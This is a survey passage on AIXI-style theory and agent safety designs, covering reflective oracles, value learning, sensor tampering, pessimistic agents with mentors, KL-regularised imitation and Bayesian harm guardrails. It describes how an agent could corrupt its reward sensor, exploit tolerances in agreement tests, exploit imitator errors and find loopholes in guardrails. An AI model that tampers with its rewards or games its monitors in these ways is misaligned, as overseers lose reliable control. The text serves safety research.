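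A program can use such questions to measure a probability. For a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle answers no for *p* = 1/2, yes for 1/4 and no for 3/8, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.375. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of 1/1024.

An agent with two actions, A and B, can also choose the better one with a single question. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

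$$\frac{V(A)-V(B)+1}{2},$$

where *V* is an action's value, between 0 and 1, and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, it takes A, and otherwise B. When the values are exactly equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is best. This removes the problem of exact ties, which raised AIXI's upper bound by one level.

In matching pennies, suppose the person plays heads with probability *q* and the agent plays heads with probability *r*. Heads is worth *q* to the agent and tails is worth 1 − *q*, so its machine outputs 1 with probability *q*. Heads is worth 1 − *r* to the person and tails is worth *r*, so her machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. Each plays heads if the oracle answers yes.

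If *q* were greater than 1/2, the agent would always play heads. The person's machine would then never output 1, so she would always play tails and *q* would be 0. If *q* were less than 1/2, the agent would always play tails, so the person would always play heads and *q* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 1/2. The same reasoning gives *r* = 1/2. Together these values form the Nash equilibrium, and neither player has to simulate the other to reach it.

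### Approximating the oracle

The original proof that reflective oracles exist does not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable by describing a search for it:

1. List all possible questions in a fixed order.
2. In round *k*, consider the first *k* questions and give each a probability of the answer yes, in multiples of 2^−*k*. In round 2, for example, there are two questions with five options each, so there are 25 combinations.
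3. Run the machines in these questions for *k* steps, using the proposed answers, and reject any combination that their outputs already contradict.
4. Extend a surviving combination to the next round with finer probabilities. If no extension survives, go back and try another.

Since a reflective oracle exists, some branch of the search never fails. Each round has only finitely many combinations, so the search can return to any given round only finitely often, and the estimate for every question converges. But a machine that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print something that contradicts an earlier answer, so there is no way to tell when the search has settled.

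A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it is weaker than a halting oracle. For example, a machine could run a program and output 1 if the program halts. When asked whether this machine outputs 1, the oracle must answer yes if the program halts. If the program runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may still answer yes.

### What the players learn

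Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can produce, with the oracle filling in any missing probability. This class contains all computable environments, the universal mixture over the class itself, and any computable game whose other players are best responders to such mixtures. A Bayesian agent can therefore give positive probability to a world in which others are as capable as it is. With the limit-computable oracle, the agent's policy is limit computable, as is near-optimal AIXI.

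Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to prove the link to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which the 2016 paper claimed without a full proof. They construct the required set of policies and show that in a known, computable game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs about this set come close to playing an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

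Earlier impossibility results seemed to exclude this. John Nachbar's results, for example, assume that for every random policy in the set there is a deterministic policy whose actions the random policy always takes with at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective set breaks this assumption because it contains a random policy that, in each round, avoids the action a different deterministic policy would take, so every deterministic policy in the set fails to match it at some point.

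The convergence result depends on the players knowing the game. For an unknown game, Leike and colleagues construct beliefs under which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither tries because each believes that any change will probably bring a reward of 0 forever. They therefore never discover that this belief is wrong.

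Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in a computable game, the probability that each is playing an epsilon-best reply tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist. However, they may never learn how the others would respond to actions that nobody takes.

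### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from what she does, and she may choose her actions to inform the machine. The definition of a game in Leike and colleagues' paper covers shared payoffs, and the reflective class can include a person who plays a best reply to the machine. The machine can then learn to predict her even if she predicts it accurately and acts on that prediction.

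An agent can predict a person's actions without learning her goal. In the convergence theorem for known games, each player knows its own payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues remark that knowing another player's payoffs wouldn't help, because their players don't assume that the others choose well. A value learner, however, needs to know the person's payoffs. To infer them from her behaviour, it needs a rule connecting the two, such as Dewey's *P*₂, and a grain of truth about her policy doesn't provide one. The theorem for unknown games doesn't solve this problem, since it assumes that every player observes its own rewards.

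Even if the machine knew the goal, an equilibrium could be a poor outcome. Suppose a traveller books a hotel while her assistant books her transport, and each can choose the airport or the coach station. The trip is worth 1 to each if both choose the airport, 0.6 if both choose the coach station, and 0 if they choose differently. Once both always choose the coach station, neither can gain by changing alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium, and each gets 0.4 less per trip than if both chose the airport. Talking to each other would help, but the theorems don't guarantee that the players will learn to use conversation well.

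The construction also assumes that all reflective players use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can answer the permitted questions differently, so two players with different oracles might not predict each other correctly. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is unnecessary if the person is computable and doesn't consult an oracle, because the class contains all computable environments.

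### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as inputs from outside. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues instead define an embedded agent that considers whole universes, each of which generates both the percepts and the agent's actions. The agent is therefore also uncertain about its own policy. The paper gives two constructions that place such agents among their own hypotheses. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which the paper proves exists.

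| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a question is about | The output of any chosen machine | The next bit, as predicted by a universal mixture |
| Programs that stop producing output | The oracle may assign their missing probability to either output | Their missing probability doesn't count |
| Agents' starting weights | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Can cover an endless future | Approximate, over a finite number of cycles that may grow |

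Because the agent has beliefs about its own policy, its actions can be evidence about other agents. If two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so cooperating is the better choice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's weights create some link between agent and environment for any reference machine, because a universe whose parts share code has a shorter description.

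This link could mislead a value learner. The travel assistant gave price a probability of 0.7, and asking first was worth 0.9. Suppose it believes that it books the coach without asking 45% of the time in universes where the traveller cares about price, but only 10% of the time where she cares about speed. Asking is equally likely in both. If it treats booking the coach as evidence, the probability of price becomes

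$$\frac{0.7\times0.45}{0.7\times0.45+0.3\times0.1}\approx0.91,$$

so it books the coach without asking. That is reasonable if the link is real, perhaps because people who care about price tend to buy assistants that do too. If the link comes only from the assistant's starting weights, the coach is still right just 70% of the time.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a state in which each agent's beliefs predict what it observes and its policy is best according to those beliefs. But they prove that, in any environment, every combination of deterministic policies meets this condition under some set of beliefs. For example, an assistant that never asks questions would qualify if it believed that asking leads to disaster.

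### The agent's own hardware

A universe in this framework can describe the computer the agent runs on, including what happens if someone damages or reprograms it. But an agent that plans over an endless future replaces its prediction of its own actions with the policy it is considering, so it assumes it will still carry out its plan even in a future where someone has overwritten its program. An agent that plans only a few cycles ahead uses its self-prediction for all later actions, so it can account for the change if it correctly predicts what the new program would do.

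Neither version accounts for the time and computing power it needs to choose an action. An ideal agent can calculate for any length of time between two actions and consult an oracle that no computer can implement. While a real assistant is still calculating, the person it serves may change her mind or switch it off.

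## What happens to safety proofs when the beliefs are approximate

Several designs in the AIXI tradition have proofs that the agent will not corrupt its evidence, or will not cause a new kind of disaster. These proofs assume that the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly, but any agent that a computer can run has approximate beliefs. How much of a proof still holds depends on which step requires exact beliefs and on the direction in which the approximation errs.

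### Rewards as evidence about utility

In value reinforcement learning, a design by Everitt and Hutter, the agent still receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the world. A judge, such as a chess referee, scores the state with the true utility function and sends the score as a reward. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, the reward it receives may differ from the one the judge sent.

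The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* says which states and rewards it expects to observe. *C* gives each utility function *u* a probability. An honest reward equals *u*(*s*), so *C* also implies a probability for each reward, which is the total probability of the functions that give *s* that score. After seeing reward *r* in state *s*, the agent discards every function that gives *s* a different score. The value of an action *a* is

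$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

On its own, this formula still makes *V*(*a*) equal to the expected reward. Every function consistent with the reward *r* gives the state the score *r*, so the last sum always equals *r*.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess player gives probability 2/3 to a function that scores a loss as −1 and probability 1/3 to one that scores a loss as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. If the player loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only the second function fits the reward, so the value of this plan is 1. The player therefore prefers this plan to a neutral position, although it believes that losing is probably bad.

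Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree. In every state that the action might lead to, *B*(*r* | *s*) must equal *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward. The rigged sensor fails this test, because *B* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while *C* gives it 1/3. For a permitted action, the probability of the reward cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

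The observed reward no longer appears in the value, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. An honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the player prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from whatever reward arrives. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, because the test only compares two numbers that the agent already has.

Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy world with 20 states, each of which combined one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed the maximum, 3. The agents could go straight to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out its probabilities for ten utility functions from what *B* predicted in two states known to have honest sensors. Under most settings,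 the test permitted only states with an honest sensor. This confirms the algebra in a world small enough for exact calculation, where the designers had given *B* a correct description of every sensor.

### Dewey's footnote

Dewey's value learner has no such test. In a footnote, Dewey remarks that the agent cannot purposefully shift the probabilities of its own utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, repeats the remark with the condition that the distribution over utility functions is "well-behaved". The condition does all the work. The remark holds if *P*₁, which predicts histories, and *P*₂, which judges utility functions, both come from a single joint distribution in which the agent's action has no effect on which function is right. The average future probability of a function *U* is then

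$$\sum_h P_1(h\mid a)\,P_2(U\mid h)=\sum_h P(U,h\mid a)=P(U).$$

The leading question that always got the answer "price" violated this condition, because the answer counted as honest evidence under *P*₂ even though it was certain under *P*₁.

An agent can have a reason to avoid learning about its values even if learning would leave its average belief in each utility function unchanged. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with a deliberately absurd example. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce three of one but only one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If it does the easier thing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It could first ask a reliable source which is right, but it expects the answer to be whichever is harder. It would then produce one of the right thing,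 for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Its average belief in each utility function is 1/2 whether or not it asks, so checking the averages would not reveal the problem.

Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". The kind of joint distribution described above meets this stricter condition automatically. An agent that expects the answer already believes it, so it gains nothing by avoiding it.

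Approximation can break the condition even if the designer started from one joint distribution. Suppose the travel assistant uses context trees to approximate its predictions and a short list of utility functions to approximate its beliefs about values. If the trees assign the answer "price" a probability of 0.75 and the list assigns price 0.7, then asking raises the average belief in price from 0.7 to 0.75. Improving only one of the two approximations might make this unintended bias larger.

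*Value learners & wireheading* describes another problem with limiting how far ahead the agent plans. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan that falls due after that. But a year later, the repayment will be inside the three-year window, and the hedonist will start worrying and saving. The best plan today therefore includes preventing the future self from worrying. An agent that looks *N* steps ahead has the same reason to make its successor look only *N* − 1 steps ahead. A Dewey-style agent that plans to the end of its life doesn't have this conflict.

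### Testing whether two beliefs agree

Everitt and Hutter ask how sensitive their result is to beliefs that agree only approximately, but they leave the question open. Exact agreement is a demanding requirement because no program can test for it in general, even if both beliefs are computable. This follows from the halting problem alone, though their paper does not make the argument.

As with exact ties between actions, a program can detect a difference between two computable beliefs but cannot always confirm that they agree. Take any program *Q* and a state in which the reward is either 0 or 1. Let belief *B* give a reward of 1 a probability of exactly 1/2. Let belief *C* give it 1/2 + 2^−*n* if *Q* halts at step *n*, and 1/2 if *Q* runs forever. Both probabilities are computable, because we can find the second to within 2^−*k* by running *Q* for *k* steps and answering 1/2 if it has not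 halted. The two beliefs agree if and only if *Q* runs forever, so a program that could always test for agreement would solve the halting problem.

A designer can avoid this by storing every probability as a fraction, because fractions are easy to compare. But two separately calculated probabilities will usually differ in their last digits. The agent might then have no permitted action, and Everitt and Hutter's theorem assumes it has at least one.

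The practical solution is a tolerance. A program can accept every difference below 0.005, reject every difference above 0.01 and answer either way in between. Let δ be the largest difference that the test may let through, here 0.01, let *N* be the number of reward levels, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Since *V*(*a*) equals the expected reward under *B*, and the value that the designer intended equals the expected reward under *C*, the gain from tampering in one step is

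$$\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r\,[\,B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\,]\,r\;\le\;N\delta.$$

Each bracket is at most δ and each reward is at most 1. (The calculation assumes that at least one utility function allows every reward the agent expects, since otherwise Bayes' rule would divide by zero.)

With 11 reward levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound on the gain is 0.11. The largest possible gain is only 0.03, because the probabilities must add up to one and the agent can raise some only by lowering others. An 8-bit reward, like the one in the Pac-Man test, has 256 levels, so the bound is 2.56, which is useless because no reward exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require a tolerance of about 0.00004. A better test limits the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all rewards. If this sum is at most 0.02, the gain is at most 0.01 however many levels there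 are.

A maximiser will look for any gain the tolerance allows. Suppose an honest plan has an intended value of 0.60, while a plan that nudges the sensor has an intended value of 0.58 and a gain of 0.03. Both plans pass the test, but the agent nudges the sensor because 0.61 is higher than 0.60. Even if random errors are as likely to lower a plan's value as to raise it, an agent that picks the highest value among thousands of plans tends to pick one with a large positive error.

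In a single step, the agent loses little, at most 0.03 of intended value compared with an honest plan whose beliefs agree exactly. But Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers only one action and one reward, and small shifts can add up over many cycles. If the tolerance lets the agent raise its average belief in an easily satisfied utility function by 0.01 per cycle, the agent can move that belief from 0.3 to 0.8 in fifty cycles while passing the test every time. A designer could instead compare each new belief with the original one and limit the total change over the agent's lifetime, but the test would then have to distinguish manipulation from learning.

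### Planning for the worst likely world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without a test for tampering. Their agent still maximises reward, but it avoids doing anything that has never happened before. It has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy, who can choose actions on its behalf. In each cycle it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by their current probability, and keep the most likely ones until their total exceeds a fixed share β.
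2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value, meaning its lowest expected reward in any of these models.
3. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculate what the mentor would achieve in that world.
4. Let the mentor act if that figure beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0. Otherwise, follow the policy.

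If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent plans for the worst of the first three.

The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If μ is the true world, with starting weight *w*(μ), then the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

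$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The constant *c*_E comes from an imaginary twin of the true world that behaves exactly like μ until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Before *E* happens, no observation can distinguish μ from its twin, so the ratio of their weights stays at *c*_E. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent plans for. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either chooses something else or defers. The designers don't need to know what *E* is, because the proof works for every catastrophe in the class at once, including ones that nobody could describe or would recognise in time.

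The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose that μ has a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and that describing the twin takes ten extra bits, so that *c*_E is about 1/1000. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent has to plan for all but about one part in 100 billion of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions would help by raising the weight of μ. If that weight reached 1/2, the agent could leave out one part in 200,000, but more experience would not change *c*_E.

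The agent nevertheless learns to do at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Some approximation errors don't undermine the safety argument. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans over a finite horizon and calculates model probabilities only as precisely as needed. A further adjustment would handle errors in the values. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the agent can defer whenever no action's estimate exceeds 0.01. An action that causes *E* has a true value of 0, so its estimate never exceeds 0.01.

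The argument fails if the twin is missing from the agent's models. If a computer replaces the full set of models with 1,000 random draws, and the twin's current probability is one in 2,000, the draws will miss it about 61% of the time. Context trees can react only to events visible in the last few cycles, so they include no twin for a catastrophe made up of many harmless-looking steps. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes, and they hope that approximations to pessimism will preserve the results.

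Cohen and Hutter also offer an informal argument about wireheading. In one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on the number typed at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent assigns this plan no more value than it has under the first model, so it leaves the keyboard alone. That protection also depends on having the right model in the set, and Cohen and Hutter themselves call for a more rigorous argument.

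### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and believes it could lose a lot. If *L* is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 per cycle, it rejects a new scheme that it believes has a 99% chance of yielding 1 per cycle forever and a 1% chance of yielding −100 per cycle forever, because the expected reward per cycle is only 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

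The agent otherwise maximises expected reward. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value drops to −1 or below. It also does so at random times to learn from the mentor's behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no event with a short computable description happens first through the agent's own choice. Their bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it does not depend on how complex the environment is. They also prove that the agent learns fast enough that the number of cycles, out of the first *T*, in which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3).

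The agent needs frequent mentoring for a long time. In the theorem's schedule, it starts a period of mentoring with probability *t*^(−1/3) in cycle *t*, and each period lasts longer than the last. If future rewards lose 1% of their weight per cycle, then after a million cycles a period starts about once in every 100 free cycles and lasts 230 cycles, so the mentor is still in charge about 70% of the time. After a trillion cycles, the mentor is in charge about 4% of the time.

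The safety proof relies on the same kind of hypothesis as Cohen and Hutter's does. A short program can predict good rewards until now and disaster from now on, and the universal mixture always gives that prediction some weight. A trained model that extrapolates confidently from its data may give it none. The rule for handing over control also needs an accurate value for a policy, and under the universal mixture that value is at best limit computable. An agent that stops the calculation early doesn't know whether the true value is above −1.

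One variant that Ebtekar and Cohen mention would help a little. It assigns the worst reward, −*L*, to missing probability, as the Choquet integral does. Unfinished programs that have already reproduced the history then make the agent defer too often instead of too rarely, but programs still working through the history can move the estimate either way.

### Staying close to an imitated person

A designer can also limit how far an agent departs from a trusted person's behaviour. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average evidence an observer would gain that the agent, rather than the trusted policy, was choosing the actions. If the trusted policy takes an action one time in a thousand and the agent always takes it, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the agent might take an action that the trusted policy never takes, the divergence is infinite.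 *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as the most prominent example of a system trained with such a limit.

In practice, the agent stays close to a model that predicts the person instead of to the actual person. Cohen and colleagues prove that this substitution can remove the protection even if the model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. As before, the proof uses twins. Every hypothesis about how the person behaves has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event *E* and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original hypothesis, and no data from before *E* can lower this ratio. After *E*, the agent can therefore pursue reward almost without restraint for a total penalty of about Δ bits, although the person would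 never behave that way.

More training data hardly helps. Events that have already happened are no longer unprecedented, so the simplest unprecedented event becomes only slightly more complex as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same pattern in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the policy the agent had to stay close to. With a total budget of 20 nats for a 256-token episode, the agent used much of it early in the episode to switch to saying nothing. The student then also stayed silent, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of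 the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The imitator had overestimated the probability of this simple behaviour, and the agent exploited the error. The experiment does not test the whole theorem, because silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian.

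One solution is to use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). For each action, this imitator takes the lowest probability given by any hypothesis that is still plausible, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.1. If the true description of the person being imitated is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy that stays close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the person.

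This proof still gives a valid limit if the imitator underestimates every probability; the imitator just asks for help more often. Including too many hypotheses is also safe, since it can only lower the minimum. Small overestimates weaken the limit by a known amount. If the imitator overestimates the probability of each of 256 tokens by at most 1%, the true divergence is at most 2.5 nats more than the measured one. But if the imitator gives any probability above zero to an action the person would never take, the true divergence can be infinite.

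Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The same idea can work as a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of many theories of the world is correct, but it isn't known which. Most of the theories could wrongly rate a harmful action as safe, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible.

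A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total probability of all theories ranked at or above it. Suppose the guardrail may approve actions with a probability of harm of up to 0.1:

| Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Plausible if α = 0.1? | Plausible if α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
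| 0.02 | 0.9 | No | No |

The average prediction is 0.07, so a guardrail that averages would approve the action. A guardrail that uses the highest plausible prediction would also approve it with an α of 0.1, because that prediction is 0.02. With an α of 0.05, the highest plausible prediction is 0.5, so the guardrail would block the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set and the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest plausible prediction. This holds even if the data are not independent. For independent data, they also prove a version that needs only one cautious theory, but it applies only after an unspecified number of observations.

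The guardrails were tested on a game with ten levers, each described by ten bits. A hidden ten-bit string determined the levers' average rewards, and a reward above a certain level blew up the machine and killed the agent. The 1,024 possible strings were few enough for an exact calculation. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With an α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At that setting, the guardrail's estimate of the danger was usually too low for levers with a true harm probability of 0.5. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

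A corrupted record of harm is another problem. One theory might predict real harm, while another predicts what the official record will show. As long as the record is accurate, no evidence can separate them, and a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But if an attempt succeeds, the false record would count as evidence for the theory about the record.

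As with the pessimistic imitator, errors on the cautious side reduce usefulness but not safety. If each plausible theory's prediction is accurate to within 0.01, the guardrail can add 0.01 to the bound. Leaving the true theory out of the plausible set removes the guarantee, and Bengio and colleagues say that this set is much harder to approximate than the probabilities alone. They also list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimator as an open problem. If the estimator passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searches 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass.

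*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this work by proposing Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would block an action if the estimated harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. It could also refuse questions about situations it considers extremely unlikely, because its estimates there are unreliable.

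In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a safety argument that allows for approximation from the start. They consider a network trained to approximate the Bayesian answer. They argue, without bounding each error, that a serious disaster would require the network to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few of the networks that training could produce would err this way. Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so that it creates no pressure towards these few networks. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

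This guarantee differs in kind from the earlier bounds and depends heavily on the claim that coordinated errors are rare. If harm required 20 independent mistakes, each with probability 1/10, the risk would be 10^−20. But a single network makes all the predictions, so one misunderstanding could cause all 20 mistakes at once. The theorem also measures safety against the ideal Bayesian answer, which may itself be wrong if the data are poor, and it doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A separate agent that searches for plans the guardrail wrongly approves would be looking for those mistakes.

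### Carrying the results over to language models

AIXI Labs wants to transfer results of this kind to working systems. According to its announcement, it plans to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then build practical versions for agents based on language models and test them. It credits Michael Cohen's work on conservative agents as the main inspiration for its safeguards. It also plans to attack its own safeguards, and hopes that the failures it finds will strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

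In its announcement, AIXI Labs says that practical versions will need "somewhat novel ML science", and that success seems plausible only if superintelligence takes slightly longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. It believes that agents trained with rewards over long tasks become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but accepts that this claim needs a more rigorous case. One commenter objects that developers use rewards as a signal of what they want, mostly on short tasks with a fairly secure reward channel, and that AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI Labs told another reader that it will not advocate reward training that makes language models more like AIXI.

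According to *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, another LessWrong post, statements about AIXI should be expected to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, so useful guarantees must tolerate constant factors. The post says that learning human values probably would not tolerate them, and that agents that do little damage while they keep asking for clarification are more promising. To implement pessimism, it suggests detecting inputs unlike the training data, perhaps with several expert models inside one system. Such a detector would have to do what the twins do in Cohen and Hutter's proof, which is to raise doubt at every unprecedented event, including those that look ordinary to a trained network.

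## Whether an incomputable ideal is a useful guide

The main defence of studying AIXI is that assuming unlimited computing power separates problems that need only faster hardware from those that need a new idea because nobody could write the program even for an infinitely fast computer. Perfect chess needs only faster hardware, since programmers already know that a program could achieve it by searching every line of play. If a value learner with unlimited computing power would still get people's values wrong, more computing power would not fix it.

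*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a post by Cole Wyeth, adds that nearly all theory idealises something, so what matters is whether the result is useful. But ignoring computational limits can create problems that no real machine would have. This defence of AIXI is therefore strongest for problems that remain when computation is limited.

### Behaviour and simplicity do not fix values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, including what she would say if asked, so watching her can teach the observer nothing more. The observer only has to split her behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes.

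Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner. If a traveller wants cheap trips but buys upgrades on impulse when she is tired, all five planner-reward pairs in the table predict exactly what she does.

| Planner | Reward function | What she wants, on this account | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who gives in to impulses | High for cheap trips | To save money, though she sometimes slips | Book the coach without upgrades |
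| Ignores the reward and outputs her behaviour | 0 for everything | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does at each moment | Buy the upgrades |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | To do anything except what she does | Avoid whatever she would choose |
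| The first planner, reversed | Low for cheap trips | To spend money, which she pursues backwards | Book the most expensive trip |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. A preference for simplicity usually rules out strange explanations, but here it favours them. Every correct pair contains a description of her behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces that behaviour. A few lines of code can turn that description into any of the degenerate pairs, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the degenerate ones.

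The reasonable pair is probably much longer, because it also has to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. For example, how much people will pay for goods depends partly on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If these details take 1,000 bits, the reasonable pair starts with 2^−1000 times the weight of a degenerate one. No evidence about her behaviour can change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

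Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is long, and they support this with evidence about human judgement. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so a reward function and its opposite have similar complexity. A difference of ten bits still gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, but the programming language determines which of the two is more probable.

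Penalising running time does not favour the reasonable pair either, because the pair that ignores the reward runs about as fast as a program that simply reproduces the person's behaviour. This result fits the defence of unlimited computation well, because an ideal observer and a limited one face the same problem.

The remedy is normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These cannot come from observed behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. In Dewey's value learner, the assumptions belong in *P*₂, the rule for what counts as evidence about values.

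Observing the person's thoughts might help, but it requires assumptions too. Suppose Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win and judge from her cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. These thought processes differ, but an observer can tell them apart only by knowing which parts of her thinking refer to her cards and which to Bob.

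### Bad reference machines

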